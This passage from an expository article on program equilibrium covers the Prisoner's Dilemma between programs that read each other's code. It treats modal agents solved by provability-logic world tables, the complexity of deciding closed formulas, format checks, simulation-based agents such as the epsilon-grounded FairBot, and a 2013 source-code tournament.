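| □c | T | T | T | T |
| □(¬□false → ¬c) | T | T | F | F |
| p = □c and □(¬□false → ¬c) (PrudentBot) | T | T | F | F |
| c = true (CooperateBot) | T | T | T | T |

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates. Neither agent's move changes between worlds 0 and 1, so anyone who looked only at the moves would stop too early and conclude that PrudentBot cooperates. But □false changes at world 1, which makes PrudentBot's second test fail at world 2.

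### Why the last column gives the true outcome

At world 0, □false is true, which means that PA proves a contradiction. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, at world n, PA+n is inconsistent and all the weaker systems in the series are consistent. If PA is sound, every system in the series is consistent, so none of the worlds describes the real situation. But higher worlds match it for more of the systems, and for any one match between agents, a high enough world gives the right answer.

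To show this, we can use a standard form for closed formulas. The formula □^n false is "false" with n boxes in front of it. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (Bou and Joosten, 2011) recounts a theorem that every closed formula is equivalent in GL to formulas of this kind joined by ordinary connectives. The formula □^n false is true at worlds 0 to n − 1 and false from world n onward.

An agent's move is equivalent to a closed formula, and so to a Boolean combination of formulas □^n false. Let N be the largest n in the combination. At world N and above, each of these formulas is false. If PA is sound, each is also false in reality, so the combination has the same value in reality as at those worlds. Once no boxed subformula changes value from one world to the next, none can change later, so the last column matches the worlds above N.

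The earlier columns also show which theories can prove the outcome. *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov, 2013) uses the fact that a closed formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it is true at all of these worlds. So PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at world n and all higher worlds. Two FairBots have T in every column, so PA proves that they cooperate. PrudentBot's row against CooperateBot is F only from world 2 onward, so PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects, but PA+1 does not.

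### Some matches that are hard for agents with budgets

Without budgets, CUPOD's match with FairBot takes only two columns.

| CUPOD against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| c = ¬□¬f (CUPOD) | F | T |
| f = □c (FairBot) | T | F |

Both boxed subformulas are false at world 1, so the table is complete. CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects, the same outcome Duclaux and colleagues proved for equal budgets.

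CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If x is its move and p is its opponent's, the equation is x = □(x → p). Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent whose formula mentions its own move is still a modal agent, provided that the move appears only inside □. Going up through the worlds, x stays true as long as p does. At the first world where p is false, x is still true, so x → p fails there and x is false at every higher world. The formula □p has the same values, so CIMCIC without a budget behaves like FairBot.

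When neither agent has a budget, the outcome between CUPOD and CIMCIC depends on whether PA proves its own consistency. It cannot, so CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. The match is still open when the agents have budgets.

DIMCID defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Its equation is x = ¬□(x → ¬p), where x means that DIMCID cooperates and p means that its opponent does. Every □ statement is true at world 0, so x is false there, which makes x → ¬p true. The same happens at every later world, so DIMCID defects against everyone, whether its proof budget is unlimited or just large.

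These tables do not give the length of any proof, so they do not show how large a budget two copies of FairBot_k need. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) still lists this as an open problem.

The tables are also useful for checking claims about modal agents. Arbital considers FairBot's match with an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Arbital correctly gives the second agent's move as ¬(□false or (□□false and ¬□false)), but calls this formula false.

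| FairBot against the second agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = □s (FairBot) | T | F | F |
| s = ¬□f (the second agent) | F | F | T |

The formula is in fact true if PA is sound, because □false and □□false are both false. The second agent cooperates and FairBot defects, so Arbital's conclusion about FairBot is still right.

PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, although Arbital also claims that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. FairBot has T in every column against CooperateBot, so it and the agent cooperate with each other, and each gets 2. PrudentBot has F against CooperateBot from world 2 onward. The agent therefore has F against PrudentBot from world 3, PrudentBot has F against the agent from world 4, and each gets 1. In general, Barasz and colleagues state that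 for any two modal agents that differ in at least one match with a modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### What the method costs

Each boxed subformula starts out true and can become false only once. Each world after world 0 must make at least one of them false, or the process stops. With m boxed subformulas, the table therefore needs at most m + 1 worlds. PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot has three boxed subformulas, and its table uses all four worlds.

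The number of equations also stays manageable. Suppose a match involves r agents, counting the two players and every agent that the formulas refer to, directly or through another agent. Each equation gives one agent's move against another, so there are at most r² equations.

With ten agents, there are at most 100 equations. If each has 100 symbols and ten boxed subformulas, the system has at most 10,000 symbols and 1,000 boxed subformulas, so the table needs at most 1,001 worlds. Going through all the symbols once per world takes about ten million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. Two of the 2014 authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results. The Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues is a later counterpart for agents with proof budgets.

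One could instead solve a match by writing out the closed formula that the fixed-point theorem guarantees and then evaluating it. The usual proofs of the theorem construct this formula by repeated substitution, which can make it very long. Sevilla, who wrote a program for these matches in the Wolfram Language, tried to count the boxes in one such construction and found that a naive count grows very fast. Filling in the table avoids this problem because the equations never get longer, and the program only has to store a truth value for each of their parts.

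### An agent that needs many worlds

Some agents do need a long table. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot_K, where K can be any whole number, by this formula:

¬□^(K+1) false and □(¬□^K false → p)

The first part states that PA+K is consistent. This is true if PA is sound, but PA+K cannot prove it. The second part is true when PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. The next table shows WaitFairBot_2 against CooperateBot, with c = true.

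| WaitFairBot_2 against CooperateBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □false | T | F | F | F | F |
| □□false | T | T | F | F | F |
| □□□false | T | T | T | F | F |
| □(¬□□false → c) | T | T | T | T | T |
| w = ¬□□□false and □(¬□□false → c) | F | F | F | T | T |

WaitFairBot_2 cooperates, but its row is F until world 3. The row for WaitFairBot_1000 is F at worlds 0 to 1,000 and T from world 1,001. The formula has 1,002 boxed subformulas, and the table needs 1,003 worlds.

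Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long for that part of their paper, but a short one follows from the tables.

1. The first part of WaitFairBot_K's formula is false at worlds 0 to K. At those worlds its row is F against every opponent, just like DefectBot's.
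2. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. X's row against DefectBot is F from some world h onward.
3. X's value at any world depends only on its opponent's values at lower worlds. Up to world K, X's row against WaitFairBot_K is therefore the same as its row against DefectBot. If K is at least h, X's value at world K is F.
4. At world K, ¬□^K false is true and X's cooperation is false, so the implication in WaitFairBot_K's formula fails. The □ around it is then false at every higher world, and WaitFairBot_K defects against X.

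FairBot and PrudentBot both have F against DefectBot from world 1 onward, so WaitFairBot_K defects against them for every K ≥ 1. It also defects against copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues use this family of agents to argue that no modal agent can predict every opponent well enough to respond optimally, because each has only finite predictive power.

The bound on the number of worlds depends on the number of boxes when they are all written out. If the formula gives K as a binary number, 30 digits can specify about a billion boxes, and filling in every column would take about a billion worlds. A program could avoid this work by using the fact that □^n false becomes false at world n, and skipping the worlds in between.

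### How hard the problem is in general

The method settles a match between two given modal agents in polynomial time, since both the number of worlds and the work at each world are at most proportional to the total length of the equations. This problem could therefore be NP-hard only if P equals NP. People sometimes remark that Kripke semantics may be NP-hard, like proof search, but that is true of a different problem, deciding whether a formula with variables is a theorem of GL.

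The decision problem for provability logic is PSPACE-complete. Švejdar's *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom* (2003) shows that it remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with just one variable. For closed formulas, it can be solved in polynomial time, a result that Pakhomov credits to Chagrov and Rybakov.

Pakhomov's algorithm takes time proportional to at most the fourth power of the formula's length. For each part of the formula, starting with the smallest, it stores the worlds where that part is true as a list of intervals. The list for ¬ψ contains the worlds missing from ψ's list, and the list for "ψ and χ" contains the worlds that are in both of their lists. The formula □ψ is true up to and including the first world where ψ is false. Using intervals also makes it easy to skip long stretches of worlds where nothing changes.

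The value of a closed formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest chain of worlds below that world, so a single row of worlds is enough. A variable p makes the problem harder because a single row can't represent every case: a model of GL can branch, and p can have different values on different branches.

Closed formulas are hard to decide in some modal logics. K is the basic modal logic, with only the first of GL's two axioms, and K4 adds the axiom □A → □□A. Rybakov and Chagrov proved in *Константные формулы в модальных логиках* ("Constant Formulas in Modal Logics") that deciding closed formulas is PSPACE-complete in both. In K4, the worlds that a box refers to can include the world where the box is evaluated. This allows closed formulas to distinguish many arrangements of worlds, which Rybakov and Chagrov use in place of variables. GL is K4 with Löb's axiom added, so Löb's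 axiom makes closed formulas easy to decide in GL.

Richer logics of provability can lose this advantage. Bou and Joosten add an operator for one theory's ability to interpret another, and show that deciding closed formulas in the resulting basic logic is PSPACE-hard. Pakhomov studies a logic with infinitely many operators for stronger and stronger kinds of provability. Deciding closed formulas in that logic is PSPACE-complete, but for any fixed number n of operators he gives an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the formula's length to the power n + 3.

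The hardness of formulas with one variable affects some questions about modal agents. One such question is whether an agent with the formula □A(p), where A is any formula whose only variable is p, cooperates with every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues allow an opponent to be any formula of arithmetic, including one that ignores the other agent, so p can be any statement of arithmetic. The agent therefore cooperates with everyone exactly when PA proves A(p) for every such p. By Solovay's theorem, this happens exactly when A is a theorem of GL. Deciding whether such an agent always cooperates is therefore PSPACE-complete, although finding its move against any one modal agent takes only polynomial time.

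## From source code to a modal formula, and where this fails

The table method quickly determines the outcome of a match once both agents' formulas are known. But an agent receives its opponent's source code, and the code of an arbitrary program doesn't show that its behavior matches a formula such as □p. The players can avoid this by agreeing to write their programs so that the formula is easy to find.

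### An agreed format and a host

In the online discussion of the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, one participant made two proposals of this kind. A Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs was then under way, and the participant expected any entry that searched for proofs to run out of time before finding a proof like Löb's.

The first proposal is a class of agents called ModalPrime, which all contain the same interpreter and differ only in their formulas.

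```
ModalPrime(X):   φ = my formula
                 if X is this same program with some formula ψ in place of φ
                 then fill in the table for φ against ψ
                      return my move from the last column
                 else return D
```

The formula comes with the definitions of any simpler agents it mentions, such as DefectBot in PrudentBot's second test. The check compares the rest of the two texts and confirms that every variable in ψ lies inside a □. This takes time roughly proportional to the length of the code, so filling in the table takes most of the time. The check has to cover the whole program, because a defector could include the interpreter and a cooperative formula without using either.

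Each program fills in the same table and returns its own row, without searching for a proof. So if the table shows mutual cooperation, both programs cooperate.

This holds only if the opponent's check also accepts the agent. Suppose one player widens its check to accept a second version of the interpreter, while programs in the second version still accept only each other. When the player's FairBot meets a second-version FairBot, it fills in the table, finds mutual cooperation and cooperates. But the opponent's check rejects the player's program, so the opponent defects and the player gets 0. A group can therefore extend its format safely only if all its members change together.

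In the second proposal, the players submit formulas instead of programs, and a host fills in the tables and makes the moves. A single round-robin tournament with 100 entrants has 4,950 matches. At ten million steps per match, as in the example with ten agents, the host needs about 5 × 10^10 steps, which takes under a minute at a billion steps per second.

The players have to trust the host to work out the moves correctly and carry them out. The proposal also changes the game, since nobody can submit CliqueBot or any other program that has no formula. Players can still defect by submitting DefectBot, which has a formula. Two FairBots remain an equilibrium, since no formula gets more than 2 against FairBot.

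### Why every safe check rejects some suitable partners

ModalPrime rejects a FairBot written in another programming language, even if the two would cooperate. A more ambitious check would accept any program that behaves like a modal agent, however it is written. By Rice's theorem no program can do this reliably, and LateBot shows why.

LateBot defects if a program P stops within as many steps as its opponent's code has symbols, and otherwise cooperates. If P never stops, LateBot behaves like CooperateBot, which is a modal agent. Now suppose that P stops after a million steps. LateBot then cooperates with CooperateBot, whose code is short, but defects against a copy of CooperateBot padded with a million symbols of comments. The two opponents behave identically, and a modal agent treats such opponents alike, so LateBot is not equivalent to any modal agent. A perfect check would therefore reveal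 whether P ever stops. (The argument needs P to run for more steps than CooperateBot's code has symbols, which is easy to test by running P for that long.)

Even with unlimited time, a check that accepts only programs equivalent to modal agents must fail to accept some of them. Suppose a check eventually accepted every such program and no others, but could run forever on the programs it did not accept. We could run it on LateBot while also running P. Either P would stop or the check would accept LateBot, so we would always find out whether P ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

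CliqueBot loses far more partners than ModalPrime because it accepts only one text, while ModalPrime accepts every formula in the agreed format. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other in this format although their rules differ, and a designer can write either □p or ¬¬□p without changing the outcome.

ModalPrime compares everything outside the formula as strictly as CliqueBot does. Its designers could have it delete comments and standardize variable names before comparing texts, but they would still have to agree on one interpreter. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques", and groups using different formats would be in the same position.

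When the check fails, the agent should not cooperate by default, because any DefectBot written outside the format would exploit it. Defecting is safe, but then ModalPrime and an ordinary FairBot_k get 1 each instead of 2.

The last line of ModalPrime could instead run FairBot_k's proof search. The agent would still be safe at any budget, for the same reason FairBot_k is. It would also cooperate with an ordinary FairBot_k if both budgets were large enough. PA can prove that the check fails, using a proof that records the comparison of the two texts, and the argument for two FairBots then applies. An exhaustive search would not reach that proof in any realistic time, so this option is useful only with a better way of finding proofs.

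### Rules that no modal formula expresses

Some programs have no equivalent modal formula, so even a perfect check would reject them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Why no modal formula matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy test | CliqueBot | It treats a reworded copy of itself differently |
| Statement about all agents | Cooperate if the opponent provably cooperates and provably cannot be exploited | A formula can mention only a fixed list of agents |
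| Random choice | Cooperate with probability 0.9 | A formula is either true or false at each world |
| Simulation | DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move | The opponent's move is not inside a □ |

The second example simplifies one from Barasz and colleagues, who list finding a practical way to study such agents as an open problem. They also leave open what happens when agents reason with probabilities. They expect random moves to introduce bargaining problems, because the players could then choose from many possible agreements.

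DBot is close to being a modal agent. Let q be "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". DBot's rule is ¬q, and the two nearest modal formulas are □¬q and ¬□q. They give different moves against FairBot, whose row against DefectBot is T at world 0 and F from then on. An agent using □¬q defects because that formula is false from world 1, while an agent using ¬□q cooperates because that formula is true from world 2. The table method could be extended to DBot's own rule by first settling matches against simpler agents such as DefectBot. This may fail for an agent that runs its opponent against the agent itself, because the match may then have several consistent outcomes or none.

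A rule can also fall outside the class because of the match it depends on. Suppose an agent cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with a copy of itself, and defects otherwise. CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy. A second program, which cooperates only if its opponent's text matches a stored copy of CliqueBot's, makes the same moves as CliqueBot against everyone but defects against its own copy. The agent therefore cooperates with CliqueBot and defects against the second program, whereas a modal agent would treat them alike.

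### Outcomes without limits and outcomes with budgets

The tables describe agents that search for proofs without limit, which no real program can do. Arbital therefore gives its agents a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. ModalPrime agents do not need one, because they take their moves directly from the table. But if someone recognizes the rule □p in the code of FairBot_k and uses the table to predict its move, the prediction may be wrong, because FairBot_k searches only up to its budget.

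For example, when FairBot plays CUPOD in the table, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The same happens in the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues when the two have equal budgets. But if FairBot's budget is large enough to hold a record of CUPOD's whole run, both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues wrote that, "with the right parameters", all their theorems would hold for bounded agents, but they later wrote in a note that nobody had yet proved this. Large, equal budgets are not always enough. The moves of Duclaux and colleagues' bounded PrudentBot can also depend on whether certificates of failed searches fit within the budget. The next table lists PrudentBot's move first.

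| Match | No limit on proof length | Large equal budgets, certificates do not fit | Large equal budgets, certificates fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot against its copy | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot against CUPOD | D, C | D, C | D, D |

The unlimited outcome in the last row follows from the table method. CUPOD defects against DefectBot at every world, so PrudentBot's second test always holds and PrudentBot acts like FairBot. If certificates fit within the budgets, CUPOD can prove that PrudentBot defects, so it defects too.

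Neither assumption about certificates reproduces the unlimited outcome in all three matches. Computer-checked proofs about modal agents do not remove this problem if they leave out proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe a 2026 library by A. M. Berns as the earlier work closest to their own, but the library covers only unlimited provability.

### Several kinds of provability

A designer who wants a stronger system than PA+1 for PrudentBot's second test could add a second operator, [1], instead of choosing a particular PA+n. The statement [1]φ means that φ has a proof from PA together with any true statements of the form "this program never halts". The consistency of PA+n is equivalent to the statement that a program searching for a contradiction in PA+n never halts, so [1] covers PA+1, PA+2 and all the later systems.

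The logic that Pakhomov studies continues this series. Its first operator, [0], is the ordinary □, and each later one allows more complex true statements as axioms. With n operators, a world is a sequence of n ordinals instead of a single number. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The statement [k]ψ is true at a world if ψ is true at every world that has the same first k entries and a smaller next entry.

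Each extra operator raises the exponent in Pakhomov's upper bound on the time needed to decide a closed formula. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a formula of 1,000 symbols is 10^12 steps with one operator and 10^18 with three.

Pakhomov proves that deciding closed formulas is PSPACE-complete when they may use any number of operators. He starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether a statement is true when each of its true-or-false variables has "for all" or "there is" in front of it. He replaces each variable with a closed formula that is true at some worlds and false at others, so that moving between worlds amounts to choosing values for the variables. A statement with 100 variables needs 400 operators, so the proof does not apply when the number of operators is fixed.

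### Designing an agent for a list of opponents

Even with only the ordinary □, designing a modal agent can be much harder than working out what a given one will do. The blog post *Modal SAT* considers a player who will meet each agent on a known list once and wants the highest total score. It turns this into the question of whether, given two lists of modal agents, there is a modal agent M that every agent on the first list cooperates with and that defects against every agent on the second. M must exploit any agent on both lists.

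The post says that this problem is NP-hard and that a proof will follow, but the only later post in the series does not contain it. A short proof converts the question of whether a propositional formula is satisfiable into a question about M. One such formula, from SatBot's code, is (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

1. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be agents that cooperate if PA, PA+1 and PA+2, respectively, are consistent. All three cooperate with everyone, but PA+i is the first system in the series that can prove this for X_i.
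2. Let M's moves against X₁, X₂ and X₃ represent the values of x, y and z, with cooperation meaning true.
3. Put one agent on the first list for each bracket, and leave the second list empty. The agent for "not x or z" cooperates if PA+3 proves that M defects against X₁ or cooperates with X₃. The other two follow the same pattern.
4. If all three agents cooperate with some M, then PA+3 proves that M's moves make every bracket true. If PA+3 is sound, those moves give a satisfying assignment.
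5. Conversely, suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, such as x true, y false and z true. Let M cooperate only with opponents whose cooperation PA+1 can prove but PA cannot, or PA+3 can prove but PA+2 cannot. M then cooperates with X₁ and X₃ and defects against X₂. PA+3 can prove these moves, so all three agents on the first list cooperate.

A formula with v variables needs v agents of the first kind, and PA+v instead of PA+3. The conversion takes polynomial time, so a fast method for solving Modal SAT would also test satisfiability quickly.

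This is again a worst-case result, and *Modal SAT* predicts that a program could solve practical cases quickly. Finding the highest total score may be harder than the yes-or-no question, because exponentially many combinations of moves can give the same score.

The second post, *Modal SAT self cooperation*, shows that if a suitable M exists, so does a suitable M′ that cooperates with its own copy. M′ uses two marker agents, X_n and X_(n+1), defined in the same way as X₁, X₂ and X₃, where n is larger than the total number of boxes in the listed agents. M′ cooperates with X_n, defects against X_(n+1), and cooperates with any agent that provably treats the two markers the same way M′ does. Otherwise it makes M's move. The listed agents have too few boxes to treat the two markers differently, so M′ treats those agents as M does. Its own copy provably does treat the markers differently, in the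 required way, so M′ cooperates with it. Unlike CliqueBot, M′ identifies its copies by their behavior, so it also cooperates with a copy whose formula is written differently.

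## Running the opponent's program instead

An agent can also learn its opponent's move by running the opponent's program with the agent's own source code as input. Writers on program equilibrium call this simulation. The simplest simulating agent copies the move the run returns.

```
MirrorBot(X):   return X(MirrorBot)
```

MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. In both cases one short run is enough, with no formal system or proof budget.

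### What one run establishes

Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of a program's behavior. The agent gets this proof without having to search for it or understand the code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network. An agent can run the network even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

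Simulation also needs no certificate of failure, such as the one FairBot_k needs against CupodTrollBot_k. A simulator runs CupodTrollBot_k's search to the end and reads the move, though this may take a very long time. But a proof can be far shorter than the run it describes. If a program counts to 10^18 and then cooperates, a few lines can prove that it cooperates.

| | One completed run | One proof |
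|---|---|---|
| Opponent that does not randomize | Gives its move against this agent | Gives its move against this agent |
| The opponent's moves against other programs | Gives no information | Can cover all of them at once |
| Opponent that randomizes | Gives one sample | Can give the probability of each move |
| Opponent that runs for a long time | Takes at least as long | Can be short |
| Code that nobody can interpret | Works as usual | May be impossible to find |

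### Two programs that run each other

When MirrorBot plays its own copy, each program starts by running the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever makes a move.

A time limit does not solve the problem. Suppose each MirrorBot stops its simulation after ten seconds and makes a default move. The outermost copy started first, so it reaches its limit first and makes the default move. If the default is D, two copies defect against each other. If it is C, an opponent can exploit MirrorBot by running for eleven seconds and then defecting.

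Adding a counter doesn't work either. Suppose MirrorBot_n runs its opponent against MirrorBot_(n−1), and MirrorBot_0 always cooperates. Two such programs halt and cooperate with each other. But an opponent reads different code in the simulation than in the match, so it can cooperate with MirrorBot_(n−1), defect against MirrorBot_n, and get 3.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves both problems with a random choice. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

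```
GroundedFairBot(X):   with probability ε, return C
                      otherwise, return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

The opponent reads the same code in the simulation as in the match, so it can't tell from the code which one it is in. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

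When two of these programs play each other, they halt with probability 1, because each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last run returns C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate.

Let N be the expected number of runs needed for one program's move, including the program's own run. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another run in the same position. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. The expected number of nested runs, excluding the first, is (1 − ε)/ε.

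| ε | Expected runs | Expected nested runs | Chance of more than 100 runs | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.003% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 37% | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Unlike FairBot_k, this agent is sometimes exploited. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 when it does. Making ε ten times smaller also makes the expected loss ten times smaller, but it makes the expected chain ten times longer.

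Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. In the payoff table used here, a player gets 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 extra point for defecting. An opponent that defects with probability q gains q points on average from its own defections. The ε-grounded FairBot copies these defections with probability 1 − ε, so the opponent loses 2(1 − ε)q points on average. Defecting therefore raises the opponent's score only if 2(1 − ε) is less than 1, which means ε is greater than 1/2.

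### Whether the repetition is wasteful

In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan calls the long chain a little wasteful. The time a proof based on Löb's theorem takes doesn't depend on any ε, while two simulators run each other for longer as ε shrinks. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also criticizes the run times on similar grounds. But the comparison favors proof only if the agent can find the proof quickly. A hundred runs of a three-line program take a tiny fraction of a second, while exhaustive search would never reach the proof.

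Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could shorten the chain. If it detects that both programs are ε-grounded FairBots, it can draw the chain's length at random instead of making all the calls. It could even determine that the result is C at any length and skip the simulation. Either shortcut requires the compiler to prove something about the opponent's code, though only the kind of property its designers planned for.

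Filan's other criticism is that the program, like FairBot, cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld is less sure that this is a mistake when a strategic opponent may have written the CooperateBot. That opponent might choose at random among CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each test how an agent behaves toward the previous one. An agent that defects against CooperateBot may lose the second program's cooperation.

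A designer who still wants to exploit CooperateBot could add PrudentBot's test, which runs the opponent against DefectBot first and defects if the opponent cooperates. The test takes little computation because DefectBot runs nothing, but two copies of the agent would then cooperate only about half the time. Each copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the test gives a wrong result about once in 1/ε runs, which is also the expected length of the chain. One wrong result produces a defection that all the earlier runs copy. With ε = 0.01, each copy cooperates about 99% of the time if the agent runs the test twice and defects only when the opponent cooperates both times.

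### When a simulator meets a prover

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that agents that simulate and agents that search for proofs can cooperate with each other, unlike differently worded CliqueBots. Let G be the ε-grounded FairBot and F the FairBot that searches for proofs without a length limit.

1. If PA proves that G cooperates with F, then F cooperates. This follows from F's code.
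2. If F cooperates with G, then G cooperates with F, because G either cooperates outright or copies F's move. This follows from G's code.
3. PA can therefore prove that if "G cooperates with F" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that G cooperates with F, and both cooperate.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The second step already gives that implication, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here.

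PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but G does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to accept a proof that the probability of defection is at least some number θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and G cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and G cooperates only with probability ε. With a suitable θ, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. His limit on ε is 2/3 instead of 1/2 because mutual cooperation earns 3 points in his payoff table.

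The note mostly leaves out limits on proof length. When there is a limit, G has to run FairBot_k's whole search before it can copy the result. If FairBot_k searches exhaustively and its proof is long, neither program will finish in any realistic time.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Cooper and colleagues ask how many of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain are also possible with simulation, including in games with more than two players.

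In the simplest extension to three players, each program simulates both opponents. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so the number of runs can grow without end. For ε below 1/2, the process halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

They fix the depth of the simulations in advance. Each program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and counts the numbers before it. If the count is zero, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with some numbers removed from the start. Every simulated program that follows the same rule then has a lower count, so the simulations must end. The program can respond to the whole series of simulated moves, while Oesterheld's original program responds only to the last one.

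If all the programs read the same list, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others can hold that player to. The programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because they keep repeating the same simulations. If they store the results instead, three programs with a count of ten need only 30 different simulations, and the expected time grows as a polynomial in 1/ε.

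If each program has its own list of random numbers, some outcomes are impossible to sustain. Suppose three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. The other two can therefore hold a defector to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer in the same match. Without shared random numbers, a pirate can defect three times out of four in a way that keeps the others from coordinating their response, and average more than 10.6 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game.

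This difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma table used here has this form, so simulators can sustain any pair of independent strategies that gives both players more than 1. In one such equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and gets 1.2 on average, while the second cooperates 60% of the time and gets 2.4.

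Sometimes an agent has to simulate its opponent more than once. In another of their examples, a trust game, the first player receives $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If the first player sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either returns $4 (the fair choice) or keeps it all (the greedy one). If the first player sends the money only when one simulation shows a fair opponent, the second player can raise its average payoff from $2 to $2.25 by being greedy a quarter of the time. If the first player requires a fair result in two independent simulations, being greedy that often lowers the second player's average to about $1.69.

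### Charging for computation

Under the payoffs so far, a program that takes a year gets as much as one that takes a second. Lance Fortnow (2009) proposed a model that discounts payoffs by computation time. For example, if each step takes away a millionth of the remaining payoff, then after about 693,000 steps the 2 points for mutual cooperation are worth only 1, which two DefectBots each get almost immediately.

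If simulating reduces a player's payoff even slightly, two ε-grounded FairBots are also no longer in equilibrium. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 2 and avoids the deduction. The same applies to two FairBot_k agents if searching reduces their payoffs. But if one player submits CooperateBot, the other does best with DefectBot. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it defects against CooperateBot, so a player who skips the comparison loses the other's cooperation. Critch observed in his 2019 paper that Fortnow's cooperative equilibria, like Tennenholtz's, depend on testing whether programs are equal.

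Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can pay to simulate the other. The trust game can show when simulation is worth the price. Suppose the first player believes the second will choose fairly with probability p, and can pay c dollars to learn that choice in advance.

| First player's choice | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|
| Keep the money | 3 |
| Send it without simulating | 4p |
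| Simulate, and send it only if the other is fair | 3 + p − c |

Simulating is best when c is less than both p and 3(1 − p). If p is 0.9, it is worth paying up to 30 cents to simulate. Simulation is worth at most 75 cents, when p is 0.75. It is worth nothing if the first player is already certain of the second player's choice.

If the first player always simulated, the second would always be fair, and simulating would be a waste of money. When simulating costs 30 cents, there is an equilibrium in which the first player simulates two times out of three and otherwise sends the money without simulating, while the second is fair 90% of the time. On average, the first player gets $3.60 and the second gets $2. Without simulation, the first player would keep the money and get $3, and the second would get nothing.

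In the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing an opponent's fixed move is useless, because defecting is better against either move. Analysis helps only if the opponent also reads the agent's code and rewards it for cooperating conditionally. The reward is 1 point, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If only 5% of opponents offer it and the rest always defect, analysis is worth at most 0.05 points per match.

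### Tournaments with a time limit

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong between programs that could read each other's source code. Entrants submitted functions in the programming language Scheme, and each program played every other program once. A program had ten seconds to return a move. If it failed, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. Simulating a slow opponent was therefore risky, and several entries used a timer to stop a long simulation and defect.

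There were 21 entries. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck had a large effect on these scores. Three entries that always cooperated got 24, 28 and 26 points, but all averaged about 26 when a participant ran the tournament another 100 times. In those reruns, the original top three fell to third, seventh and sixth place.

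The entry with the best average over the repeated runs cooperated with programs that always cooperate. Against all others, it waited nine seconds and then defected. Its author expected to get only 1 point from most opponents anyway, and hoped that any opponent that ran the program twice would exceed the time limit and get 0. The entry in last place searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval".

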